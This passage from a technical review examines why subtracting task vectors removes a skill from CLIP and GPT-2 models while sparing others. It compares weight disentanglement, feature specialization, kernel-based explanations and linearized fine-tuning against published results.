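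Zeng and colleagues also prove a limit on collateral damage that does not require θ0 to be a minimum. They expand the control loss around the weights that fine-tuning on the control task itself would produce, where they assume a zero gradient. For α no greater than 1, the rise in control loss is then at most

LC(3/2 + ε)

where L limits the curvature, C limits the squared length of the task vectors and ε limits the cosine similarity between them. They conclude that negation should do little harm to unrelated tasks because C is small.

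The bound is too loose to support much of that conclusion. It does not contain α, so it stays the same even as the edit shrinks to zero. With the values the paper uses to illustrate a companion bound (L = 1, C = 4 and ε = 0.2), it comes to 6.8. A classifier that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes equal probability has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so the theorem would allow an edit to erase nearly everything the model has learned about ImageNet. The bound also does not cover the target task, whose loss has to rise for the edit to be selective.

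### Comparing the account with the experiments

Adding τ and subtracting it both harm performance on the control task, as the quadratic term predicts. If the first-order term dominated there, they would have opposite effects. Adding the full task vector, which gives the fine-tuned model, lowered average ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 48.2% in ViT-B/32 and from 75.5% to 72.6% in ViT-L/14. Subtracting it also lowered accuracy. In GPT-2 Large, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to 16.6 after fine-tuning on toxic comments, and to 16.9 when the resulting task vector was subtracted instead.

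A purely quadratic effect would also do equal harm in both directions at the same distance from θ0. MNIST in ViT-L/14 allows a rough check, because the search for α presumably ended at 1. Adding the vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 0.6. These figures fit a loss of 1.6 points in either direction, plus a 1.0-point effect that hurts when adding and helps when subtracting. On this reading, the ImageNet slope was not zero and happened to favor subtraction. This is only one task, and accuracy need not follow the loss closely.

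This account fits the observation that random vectors lower target and control accuracy together. A random vector would raise the target loss in proportion to α only if it lined up with the target gradient. In a space with 100 million dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically around 0.0001, so the first-order term almost disappears. That leaves mainly the curvature term for both the target and control tasks.

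A second kind of random edit is weaker evidence than it looks. Zeng and colleagues wanted to store eight task vectors as combinations of only four directions while still being able to subtract each one. As a baseline, they projected the task vectors onto four random directions, keeping only the part of each vector that lies along them. The scores below are percentages averaged over the same eight image tasks, with ImageNet as the control. The scores for the full vectors come from Ilharco and colleagues.

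| Model | Vector subtracted | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Full task vector | 24.0 | 60.9 |
| | Random projection | 48.2 | 63.3 |
| | Four principal components | 31.9 | 61.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Full task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| | Random projection | 58.9 | 75.5 |
| | Four principal components | 17.8 | 72.4 |

The random projections removed little or nothing, and more random directions did not help. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the random directions not lining up with the tasks. But a random projection onto four dimensions keeps only about 4/d of a vector's squared length, where d is the number of weights. With 100 million weights, the projected vector is about 5,000 times shorter than the original, so at α up to 1 the edit subtracts practically nothing. The random vectors that Ilharco and colleagues used are a better test of whether direction matters because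 they were as long as the task vectors.

The principal components are the directions along which the eight vectors differ most, so they keep much more of each vector. Subtracting vectors rebuilt from four components worked about as well as subtracting the originals in ViT-L/14, but clearly less well in ViT-B/32.

The quadratic argument implies limited damage on pre-training-like data as a whole, but not on a single task whose gradient lines up with τ. Ilharco and colleagues mention that adding the MNIST vector improves accuracy on SVHN, the other digit task, so to first order, subtracting it should reduce accuracy on SVHN.

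The argument also does not explain the size of the control coefficient. The CLIP experiments allowed α up to 1, where the edit is as long as the whole of fine-tuning and the factor α² does little to limit the damage. If the control loss in the example rose by 5α² instead of 0.2α², it would rise by 1.25 at α = 0.5, more than the target loss, even with a gradient near zero. Fine-tuning could in principle have moved the weights along directions in which the ImageNet loss curves steeply, so an explanation of why other tasks keep their accuracy has to show why it mostly did not.

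## Weight disentanglement as an explanation of why other tasks are spared

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that subtracting a task vector spares other tasks because of weight disentanglement. On this account, fine-tuning on digits, for example, moves the weights in a direction that hardly affects the outputs for other pictures.

### The property in symbols

Suppose there are T tasks. Let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, such as all photographs of house numbers, and let τ_t be its task vector. No input may belong to two tasks. From here on, f(x; θ) is the model's whole output for an input x, not only the margin. The coefficients α_t can have either sign, and a negative one means subtraction. A model has the task-arithmetic property if, for every choice of coefficients in some range,

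f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αTτT) = f(x; θ0 + αtτt) for x in D_t

f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αTτT) = f(x; θ0) for x in none of the sets

Each task vector affects the model's output only on inputs from its own task, so none of the vectors changes the output on inputs that belong to no task.

Weight disentanglement expresses the same behavior as a sum:

f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αTτT) = g0(x) + g1(x; α1τ1) + … + gT(x; αTτT)

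Each function g_t is zero outside D_t, and g0 is zero inside all of the sets. So g1 contributes to the model's outputs only on the first task's inputs, where it describes how they change as one scales τ1. The functions need not be linear in the weights, so a model can be disentangled even if its outputs don't change in proportion to the edit.

Task negation uses a single vector with a negative coefficient, which reduces the property to

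f(x; θ0 − ατ) = f(x; θ0) for every x outside D

If this held exactly, the edit would change the model's outputs only on the target's inputs. It does not hold exactly for CLIP, since negation lowered its ImageNet accuracy. It is therefore more useful to ask how closely a model approximates the property, and for how large an α.

### Measuring the error

To measure the departure from disentanglement, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take two tasks and compare answers. The disentanglement error ξ(α1, α2) is the sum of two shares:

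- the share of task 1's inputs on which the model with both vectors answers differently from the model with only α1τ1
- the share of task 2's inputs on which the model with both vectors answers differently from the model with only α2τ2

The error ranges from 0 to 2. Negating task 1 corresponds to α1 = −α and α2 = 0. The first comparison is then between two identical models, so its share is zero. The error is therefore the share of task 2's inputs on which subtracting ατ1 changes the model's answer. This is a stricter measure of collateral damage than the change in accuracy, because it includes switches from one wrong answer to another and because new correct answers can't offset new mistakes.

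In this example with invented numbers, task 1 is digits and task 2 is cars. Each task has two test images and only two possible classes, so the sign of the margin decides the answer.

| Image | Margin at θ0 | Change from adding τ1 | Margin at θ0 − 0.5τ1 | Margin at θ0 − τ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit A | 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Digit B | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Car C | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
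| Car D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.2 |

At α = 0.5, the model gets both digits wrong and both cars right, so ξ(−0.5, 0) is 0. At α = 1, it also gets car D wrong, and ξ(−1, 0) is 0.5. The margins of both cars had already moved at α = 0.5, which breaks the exact equality in the definition, but the error changes only when an answer flips.

For CLIP ViT-B/32, the researchers computed the error on several pairs of the eight image tasks, using 2,048 test images from each dataset and 20 evenly spaced values from −3 to 3 for each coefficient. They found little error in a small region around θ0, and more once both coefficients exceeded 1. They think this is why the best α in task arithmetic is usually below 1. The grid includes subtracting up to three times each task vector, but they describe where the error grows only for positive coefficients. The grid also has no point that negates one task alone,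 because the coefficient values skip zero (the nearest are about ±0.16).

What matters is how far the low-error region extends from θ0 compared with the length of the task vectors. Very close to θ0, the error is low for any model, because it is zero when both coefficients are zero and a tiny edit flips few answers. For textures (DTD) and scenes (SUN397), Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the low-error region extends further in larger versions of CLIP. Negation also removes more of the target in ViT-L/14 than in the smaller models, and this match is some evidence that the error measures something relevant to negation.

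### Locality without forgetting

Disentanglement restricts what subtraction does only on inputs outside the target's. For example, a task vector of all zeros satisfies the definition, even though subtracting it removes nothing.

A less trivial case involves the earlier photograph, whose margin is still 2.5 after negation at α = 1. If every target image were like this one and no other output changed, the model would be perfectly disentangled and would still classify every target image correctly after negation.

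Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues distinguish disentanglement from performance, noting that a disentangled model can do badly on a task. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) repeats this point and their claim that disentanglement is the only necessary condition for task arithmetic. The claim is right for task arithmetic as they define it, in terms of exact outputs, but too strong for negation as experimenters score it. An edit can shift every ImageNet margin slightly without changing accuracy, and subtracting one vector doesn't depend on how several vectors combine.

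So disentanglement could at most explain why other tasks are spared. The drop on the target still depends on the argument about slopes.

### What pre-training contributes

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call it trivial to show that disentanglement and the task-arithmetic property are equivalent. The proof defines g_t as the model's output on task t's inputs and zero elsewhere. Saying that other tasks are spared because the model is disentangled therefore comes close to restating that subtraction leaves them alone.

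I think the objection is largely correct about the definition, but the definition is still useful. It turns a loose claim about average accuracy into one about individual outputs over a range of coefficients, and researchers can measure how far a given model departs from it. However, the definition does not identify a cause.

Pre-training is at least part of the cause of weight disentanglement. To test this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned networks whose weights were still random, then added all eight task vectors to the random weights. The scores are average accuracies in percent. The last column shows the same addition starting from CLIP's pre-trained weights.

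| Model | Random weights | Fine-tuned on one task | All eight vectors added | Same addition with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 5.3 | 48.5 | 5.5 | 71.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8 | 40.6 | 4.5 | 75.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 5.2 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 85.1 |

ViT-B/32 learned the tasks moderately well one at a time, but adding the vectors left it no better than before training. Since the two smaller untrained networks could learn most of the tasks, the researchers conclude that the untrained networks failed because their weights were not disentangled.

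This experiment covered only addition. Negation has no direct equivalent, because a random network has no ability to lose and no ImageNet accuracy to protect. The experiment is relevant to negation because of the disentanglement error, which was high on every pair of tasks the researchers tried with a randomly initialized ViT-B/32. Part of that error may simply reflect poor learning. Networks that learn a task poorly probably classify many images by thin margins, so small disturbances in any direction would flip those predictions. ViT-L/14, at 18.0%, had hardly learned the tasks.

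The kind of pre-training also seems to matter. After the addition of all eight task vectors, a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet with class labels reached 54.9% accuracy, while CLIP's ViT-B/16, pre-trained on images with captions, reached 75.5%. The ImageNet model kept about 52% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each task alone, and the CLIP model kept 80%. This is not a clean comparison, because the ImageNet model also needed a newly trained classifier for every task. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) states that researchers do not yet understand how factors such as the training data and the training algorithm influence disentanglement.

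### Separate features for separate tasks

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific cause, called task-feature specialization. The paper treats each column of a weight matrix as producing one internal feature of the input. A feature belongs to a task if changing its value would change the model's output on that task's inputs. Under task-feature specialization, no feature belongs to two tasks, so recognizing cars and reading digits would rely on different columns of the same matrix.

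To first order, adding the digit vector changes the output for a photograph of a car by

Σ (change in column k from digit training) · (gradient of the output for this car with respect to column k)

where the sum runs over all columns in all layers. If column k belongs to digits, then under specialization it doesn't belong to cars, and the gradient is zero. If it doesn't belong to digits, the digit loss did not depend on it, so fine-tuning never moved it, and the change is zero. Every term vanishes. Subtraction only multiplies the sum by −α, so it leaves the car outputs alone as well.

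An example with three columns of one weight each shows the effect of two tasks sharing a column. Digit training changes the columns by (0.4, 0, 0), and the car gradient is (0, 1.5, −0.7), so the products of matching entries sum to zero. If the car task also used the first column, with a gradient of 0.5, the sum would be 0.2, and subtracting the digit task vector at α = 1 would lower the car output by 0.2.

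This argument answers the circularity objection better than the definition does, because it derives the sparing of other tasks from the model's internal organization. However, the proof holds only to first order, and ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP departs from that approximation. Liu and colleagues also concede that full specialization rarely occurs in practice. It probably doesn't occur for the two digit tasks, MNIST and SVHN. The MNIST vector also affects accuracy on SVHN, presumably because both tasks use features for digit shapes.

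To check whether CLIP's features are even roughly specialized, Liu and colleagues measure the angles between columns. Specialization should make features of different tasks uncorrelated. If a layer's inputs are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, which the researchers expect from the normalization inside these networks, then columns that belong to different tasks must be at right angles. In a pre-trained CLIP ViT-B/16, the angles between pairs of columns cluster sharply around 90 degrees.

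Random columns would do the same. In a layer with 768 rows, a typical size for this model, the angle between two random columns has a standard deviation of about 2 degrees around 90. Liu and colleagues argue by Bayes' theorem that observing right angles should raise one's confidence in specialization, on the assumption that an arbitrary network need not have them:

P(specialization | right angles) = P(specialization) / P(right angles)

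If almost every network has nearly perpendicular columns, the denominator is close to 1 and the observation barely changes the probability. The randomly initialized networks support this, since their columns should also be nearly perpendicular even though their disentanglement error was high. The clustering near right angles is therefore very weak evidence that pre-training produced specialized features.

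### Training for disentanglement

Liu and colleagues also propose a way of getting better task vectors from a model whose features overlap. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. For each weight matrix, with ΔW the change from fine-tuning, the penalty is

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and the double bars mean the sum of squared entries. It is zero when the columns of ΔW are all perpendicular and each has length one. The authors tested negation on the usual eight tasks with the 95% rule, both for full fine-tuning and for fine-tuning that changes only the attention layers, the part of the network that combines information from different regions of an image. The scores are average percentages.

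| Fine-tuning | Model | Target, standard | Target, OrthoReg | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | ViT-B/32 | 25.05 | 18.55 | 63.91 | 64.07 |
| Full | ViT-B/16 | 20.29 | 19.51 | 66.38 | 67.42 |
| Full | ViT-L/14 | 18.09 | 16.33 | 74.39 | 75.39 |
| Attention only | ViT-B/32 | 19.39 | 15.67 | 64.90 | 64.16 |
| Attention only | ViT-B/16 | 19.20 | 14.78 | 67.75 | 66.81 |
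| Attention only | ViT-L/14 | 24.85 | 14.67 | 76.42 | 75.40 |

The authors highlight the last row, where OrthoReg lowers target accuracy by a further 10.18 points. The loss on ImageNet doubled, from about 1.0 to about 2.0 points below the unedited model's 77.44%, although the authors say ImageNet performance was not compromised.

The standard edit also stopped at 76.42% on ImageNet, above the 95% floor of about 73.6%. Relaxing the threshold to 90% and then to 80% left both of its scores unchanged, so the search had presumably reached its upper limit of α = 1. A larger α might have removed more of the target with the same loss of ImageNet accuracy. OrthoReg's penalty pulls short columns up toward length one as well as long ones down, so it could have produced a longer vector, and the same cap on α would then have allowed a bigger edit. The 10.18 points therefore don't measure how much better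 the direction became.

Full fine-tuning gives more convincing evidence. OrthoReg gave lower target accuracy and higher ImageNet accuracy in all three models, and a longer vector alone would probably not do both. It reduced target accuracy by a further 6.5 points for ViT-B/32, but by less than 2 for each of the other two. Fine-tuning a linearized model lowered target accuracy more than OrthoReg did with full fine-tuning.

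None of this tests task-feature specialization. The theorem behind OrthoReg explicitly allows features to overlap. It assumes the updates for two tasks are independent random draws from the matrices with perpendicular columns, and such draws are nearly perpendicular to each other anyway in so many dimensions. The measured cosine similarities between task vectors did fall with OrthoReg, but by the same theorem that can happen even when the tasks share features. OrthoReg looks like a useful training method, but its success is little evidence for or against the proposed cause.

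### Behaviors that share their inputs

The definition requires each task to have its own inputs. Image datasets mostly satisfy this, and so did the language test by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who found a low-error region in the text model T5-Base for a movie-review task and a question-answering task. Unwanted behaviors often don't have their own inputs. In the GPT-2 toxicity experiment, the toxic and the harmless texts all continued the same prompt. If that prompt belongs to the toxic task, disentanglement doesn't limit how subtraction affects the harmless texts. And since almost any prompt can lead to a toxic reply, the set D could include nearly every prompt, so disentanglement would require the model's behavior to stay the same on very few prompts.

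Counting all the words so far as the input would only partly repair the definition. It separates many of the inputs, because once a reply has turned toxic, its context differs from that of any harmless reply. But where the next word could begin either kind of reply, both kinds still share the same input. The edit has to change the model's output at those points, because making toxic replies less likely makes the others more likely.

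A better repair compares whole replies and drops the demand for identical outputs. Call an edit local on a prompt if it preserves the relative probabilities of the harmless replies:

P_edited(reply | prompt, harmless) = P_original(reply | prompt, harmless)

In GPT-2 Large, subtracting the task vector raised the share of non-toxic texts from 95.2% to 99.2%. A perfectly local edit would have made each non-toxic text about 4% more likely, leaving their relative frequencies unchanged. If some non-toxic texts became much rarer, such as those that mention religion, that would be collateral damage even though the prompt was the same.

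This version makes sense as a standard, but it lacks the original's support. The toxicity experiments measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which can't show whether harmless replies to the same prompt kept their proportions. Task-feature specialization doesn't directly apply either. It assigns features to tasks by their inputs, so when two behaviors share a prompt, the same features may affect both. Extending it would require assigning features by which replies they make more likely, then proving the result again.

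The closest evidence comes from *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies how negation depends on the relation between two tasks. It analyzes a transformer with one layer and one attention head, where each task is to decide which of two opposed patterns is more common in the input. The edited model is θ0 + τ1 − ατ2, so it learns the task to be kept while it loses the other, which is easier than ordinary negation. The paper proves that this works for any α of zero or more when the tasks are unrelated. When the tasks conflict, α has to fall in a range that depends on the strength of the conflict, and the guarantees for negation do not extend to tasks that help each other. Experiments with a trained network that classified colored digits as odd or even showed the same dependence. When color was informative in one dataset and irrelevant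 in the other, the best α was 0.6, and accuracy fell to chance (50.3%) on the unwanted task but stayed at 95.0% on the other. When the two datasets paired color with parity in opposite ways, accuracy was 5.0% on the unwanted task and 94.2% on the other. When they paired them in the same way, the best α was zero, because subtraction could not lower one accuracy without lowering the other at least as much. Toxic and harmless replies to a prompt resemble conflicting tasks in that they compete for probability, but they also rely on the same grammar and knowledge of the subject, and subtracting what they share would be expected to damage both.

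## The kernel account and the evidence from linearized models

The definition of weight disentanglement does not explain why subtracting a task vector changes the output for one picture and not for another. According to the kernel account, the size of the change depends, to first order, on how similar the picture is to the fine-tuning examples, as measured by the pre-trained network's gradients. This is an approximation for an ordinary network, but it is exact for a linearized model, which researchers can also train.

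### From gradients to similarities

Let f be a single number in the output, such as the logit of one class, and let f0(x) be its value on input x in the pre-trained model. The linearized model keeps only the first-order effect of moving the weights by v:

f_lin(x; θ0 + v) = f0(x) + v·∇f(x; θ0)

The output is still a complicated function of the picture x. It is linear only in the weight change v, so doubling v doubles the change in the output.

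Suppose someone fine-tunes this model by gradient descent. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights is ∇f(x; θ0) at every stage of training, so each step moves the weights by some multiple of each training example's gradient. The task vector is the running total:

τ = β1∇f(x1; θ0) + … + βn∇f(xn; θ0)

The weight βi is positive if training on balance pushed the output up on example xi, and negative if it pushed the output down. Putting this τ into the linearized model gives the form that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use:

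f_lin(x; θ0 + τ) = f0(x) + Σ βi k(xi, x)

k(xi, x) = ∇f(xi; θ0)·∇f(x; θ0)

The function k is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when a weight change that raises the output on one input also tends to raise it on the other. Task negation flips the sign of the sum and scales it by α:

f_lin(x; θ0 − ατ) = f0(x) − α Σ βi k(xi, x)

An input with almost no similarity to any training example therefore keeps almost the same output. Here is an example with two training examples, each with β = 1:

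| Input | Similarity to x1 | Similarity to x2 | Sum | Shift at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Control | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.035 |

If the correct class had led by 0.5 on both inputs and the other logits stayed the same, it would now trail by 0.3 on the target input but still lead by 0.465 on the control input.

Real tasks have thousands of examples, and the β include both positive and negative values. Many tiny similarities can add up to a sizable shift, and large ones can cancel, so the relevant comparison is between the whole sum for a control input and the whole sum for a target input. The formula for τ also assumes plain gradient descent, but the CLIP experiments used AdamW, so the sum over similarities is an idealization there. The shift −ατ·∇f(x; θ0) is still exact for a linearized model.

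This may seem to conflict with the earlier argument that the control loss rises with α², since here every output shifts in proportion to α. The two agree if the shifts on control inputs help about as often as they hurt. Their first-order effects on the average loss then cancel, and the remaining effect depends on the average squared shift. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) writes this average, for a linearized model, as

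α² τᵀGτ

where G is a matrix computed from the gradients on the control inputs. The paper's method, TAK, uses this expression as a penalty during fine-tuning. For a squared loss, G is also the standard approximation to the Hessian. This helps with the question that the quadratic argument left open, which was why fine-tuning mostly avoided directions in which the ImageNet loss curves steeply. On the kernel account, the loss curves gently along τ because ImageNet pictures have little kernel similarity to the fine-tuning pictures.

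*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) uses the same kernel to predict how training on a second task will shift a network's outputs on a first. The prediction uses gradients at the network's weights before the second training begins, so one can compute it in advance. The same approach should apply to subtraction. Before fine-tuning, a developer could use the kernel to compare target and control inputs and see which abilities the edit would put at risk.

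### Localized eigenfunctions

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use the kernel's eigenfunctions to turn similarity into a formal condition for task arithmetic. For a finite set of inputs, the pairwise similarities form a square matrix K. An eigenvector of K is a list of numbers, one for each input, that is only rescaled when multiplied by K. The scaling factor is called the eigenvalue. Eigenfunctions are the equivalent for all possible inputs. Any change that linearized fine-tuning can make to the outputs is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions.

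An eigenfunction is localized on a task if it is zero on all inputs outside that task. A linearized model provably has the task-arithmetic property if it represents each task using only eigenfunctions localized on that task's inputs. This is because a sum of functions that are all zero on another task's inputs, such as images of cars, is also zero on those inputs.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because eigenfunctions that extend over several tasks can cancel. For example, suppose one digit and one car each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.1 to each other. The eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and neither is localized. But adding half of each gives (1, 0), which changes the digit's output but not the car's.

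Localization becomes necessary when the eigenfunctions that are nonzero on a task's inputs are linearly independent there, because this kind of cancellation is then impossible. Linear independence means that a weighted sum of these eigenfunctions is zero on all those inputs only if every weight is zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give the example of data spread evenly around a ring. For an untrained, fully connected network, the eigenfunctions are then sine and cosine waves. These cover the whole ring and are linearly independent on any stretch of it, so the network cannot do task arithmetic on such data. This agrees with their experiments, in which randomly initialized networks failed at task arithmetic.

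The proposition is about which functions a kernel can represent, and fine-tuning may learn a different one. For example, training on the digit alone with β = 1 changes the digit's output by 1 and the car's output by 0.1.

To check for localization in CLIP, the researchers took a ViT-B/32 trained on RESISC45, the aerial photographs, with Cars as the control. They drew 200 training images from each dataset and computed the kernel similarities between the RESISC45 images and the images in both sets. From this matrix they estimated the eigenfunctions φ, separately for each output class, and added up their squares at each image:

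E_loc(x) = Σ φ(x)²

This "local energy" was significantly higher on RESISC45 images than on Cars images, with little difference between classes. The paper also reports localization for other pairs of datasets, but poor localization in a randomly initialized ViT-B/32.

The researchers' conclusion that task arithmetic works because of these localized eigenfunctions seems too strong. The proposition requires eigenfunctions that are exactly zero on Cars, but the experiment shows only that the energy is much higher on RESISC45 than on Cars. The sum also counts every eigenfunction equally, regardless of how much the trained model relies on it. Aerial photographs should also be fairly easy to separate from cars, whereas negation has to preserve accuracy on ImageNet, which includes vehicles and buildings.

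Measurements by Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the localization is only partial. They fine-tuned linearized ViT-B/32 models and computed the average squared size of the first-order change in the output, τ·∇f(x; θ0), for inputs from the same task and from other tasks. Across the eight image tasks, this quantity averaged about 11.6 on a task's own inputs and 6.8 on inputs from other tasks. Between Cars and RESISC45 it was 5.0, compared with 9.0 for Cars on its own inputs and 11.4 for RESISC45. These cross-task changes are much larger than the near-zero shift in the example with two training points, but they need not alter the model's answers, since a change can raise or lower all the logits together.

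### Negation in linearized models

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared three ways of negating a task, all with the 95% rule and α up to 1. The ordinary edit subtracts an ordinary task vector from the ordinary network. Post-hoc linearization subtracts the same vector in the linearized model. Linearized fine-tuning trains the linearized model and subtracts the resulting vector there. The scores are percentages averaged over the eight image tasks, with the target score first and the ImageNet score second.

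| Edit | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 / 63.4 | 55.2 / 68.3 | 64.4 / 75.5 |
| Ordinary | 24.0 / 60.7 | 19.2 / 64.6 | 18.0 / 72.5 |
| Post-hoc linearization | 14.8 / 60.3 | 10.8 / 64.8 | 12.1 / 71.8 |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 10.9 / 60.8 | 11.3 / 64.8 | 7.9 / 72.5 |

In ViT-B/32, target accuracy fell from 48.4% to 24.0% with the ordinary edit, 14.8% with post-hoc linearization and 10.9% with linearized fine-tuning, at nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. Post-hoc linearization is the most informative comparison because it uses the same task vectors as the ordinary edit, so only the network's response to them differs. Dropping the higher-order terms lowered target accuracy by a further 9.2 points in ViT-B/32, 8.4 in ViT-B/16 and 5.9 in ViT-L/14. Training the vector in the linearized model lowered it again in ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, but not in ViT-B/16.

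"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" reports that the advantage of linearized fine-tuning shrinks steadily as models grow. The trend is less clear for negation, where linearized fine-tuning beat the ordinary edit by 13.1 points in ViT-B/32, 7.9 in ViT-B/16 and 10.1 in ViT-L/14.

The lower target scores come from the linearized model, so a developer who wants them has to deploy that model, which computes both the pre-trained output and the first-order correction for every input. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimate that this takes two or three times as long as running the ordinary network. In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) measured 320 milliseconds for the linearized model and 160 for the ordinary network with ViT-B/32, and 1,152 and 364 with ViT-L/14.

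### CLIP does not fine-tune in the linear regime

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found evidence against an earlier suggestion that ordinary negation works because fine-tuning changes CLIP so little that the network stays in the linear regime, where the first-order approximation is accurate. They added ordinary task vectors to the linearized model. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the result would have been about as accurate as the fine-tuned network. It was significantly less accurate at all three model sizes, a gap they call the non-linear advantage.

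The researchers report task-addition accuracy both in absolute terms and relative to models fine-tuned on one task, which allows a rough estimate of the gap. Dividing the absolute figure by the relative one suggests that the linearized ViT-B/32 reached about 70% on single tasks, compared with 93% for the ordinary network. For ViT-L/14, the figures are about 84% and 96%. The pre-trained models started at 48% and 64%, so the first-order term accounts for roughly half of the gain from fine-tuning in ViT-B/32 and somewhat more in ViT-L/14. The researchers think the gap narrows because each weight has to change less in a larger model.

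The kernel therefore can't be the whole explanation for the ordinary network, and yet linearized models forget more cleanly. Higher-order terms seem to help learning and hinder forgetting. One possible reason is that some of them keep their sign under negation. Let c be the first-order change, as before, and q the second-order change. Then

f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f0(x) + c + q

f(x; θ0 − ατ) ≈ f0(x) − αc + α²q

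Fine-tuning raises the right class's score by c + q, and the non-linear advantage suggests that q tends to be positive on target inputs. Negation reverses c but not q, so q reduces the forgetting. For example, if c is 2 and q is 1, fine-tuning raises the score by 3. Negation at α = 1 lowers it by only 1 in the ordinary network, but by 2 in the linearized model, which has no q. Fine-tuning doesn't limit q on control inputs, so q can add collateral damage there and require a smaller α.

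Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly, but the scores of Yoshida and colleagues at a fixed α of 1 are consistent with it. In ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy was about the same after the ordinary edit (68.6%) and the linearized edit (67.9%), but target accuracy was 15.2% after the ordinary edit and 3.0% after the linearized one. In ViT-B/32, the linearized edit did better on both measures, with 6.3% on the target and 57.2% on ImageNet, compared with 10.9% and 44.7% for the ordinary edit. The comparison is confounded because the two kinds of fine-tuning produce different task vectors.

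The evidence against a purely linear explanation is stronger for addition than for negation. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added all eight task vectors to ViT-B/32, post-hoc linearization lowered average accuracy from 71.4% to 57.1%, so addition benefits from the higher-order terms. They found no such benefit for negation.

### Penalizing the shift on other tasks

If the first-order shift on other inputs causes collateral damage, then training a task vector to make that shift small should reduce the damage and leave room for a larger α. Yoshida and colleagues tried this. They point out that linearizing a model does not by itself make it disentangled, because τ·∇f(x; θ0) also has to be zero on the other tasks' inputs. They call the average squared size of this product τJp, the product of the task vector and the Jacobian (the matrix of gradients for all the outputs). Their method fine-tunes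 a linearized model with τJp as a penalty:

total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ‖τ·∇f(x′; θ0)‖²

Here x′ is an input from another task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs images from the other tasks but no labels. In ViT-B/32, it reduced the average τJp between different tasks from 6.8 to 1.2, while the value on a task's own inputs fell only from 11.6 to 8.8. Negation improved as the kernel account predicts. The scores are again average percentages, for linearized fine-tuning with and without the penalty:

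| Model | Target, no penalty | Target, τJp penalty | ImageNet, no penalty | ImageNet, τJp penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 11.8 | 6.7 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8.3 | 3.7 | 72.2 | 73.0 |

The lower target scores depend on tuning α, which Yoshida and colleagues allowed to go up to 3. At α = 1, the penalty reduced the edit's effect on both tasks. ViT-B/32 scored 11.8% on the target and 62.5% on ImageNet with the penalty, compared with 6.3% and 57.2% without it.

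In linearized models, forgetting should continue at large α. The output changes linearly along the line θ0 + sτ, and the usual losses are convex functions of the output, so the loss is also convex in s, which means its slope never decreases as s grows. If the fine-tuned model at s = 1 has the lowest loss on the line, the loss keeps rising as s falls to zero and below. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that negation has no optimal α in theory, and that only the damage to other tasks limits how large α can be. In ordinary networks, the loss is not guaranteed to keep rising in this way.

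The experiment provides good evidence that the first-order shift matters, but little evidence about abilities outside the penalty. The penalty used images from the other seven tasks and from ImageNet, so the method trained the vector to spare the control task. The baselines are also puzzling. The paper lists an ImageNet accuracy of 66.7% for the unedited ViT-B/32, which would put the 95% floor at about 63.4%, above all the tuned scores for that model. Those scores fit the 63.4% baseline in other papers much better, so the listed baseline may come from a different evaluation.

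Yoshida and colleagues also repeated the toxicity experiment with GPT-2 Small. With α fixed at 1, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 29.4 to 95.7 after the ordinary edit and to 66.7 after the linearized one, but only to 30.7 with the penalty. The number of toxic texts in 1,000 fell from 13 to 0 with both the ordinary and linearized edits, and to 5 with the penalty. When they tuned α within the usual limit of 0.5 points of perplexity, the counts were 11 for the ordinary edit, 9 for the linearized edit and 4 with the penalty. These counts are too small to rank the methods reliably. The difference in perplexity at α = 1 is much clearer, although the two edits that raised perplexity more also removed all the toxic texts.

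### Distilling linear behavior into an ordinary network

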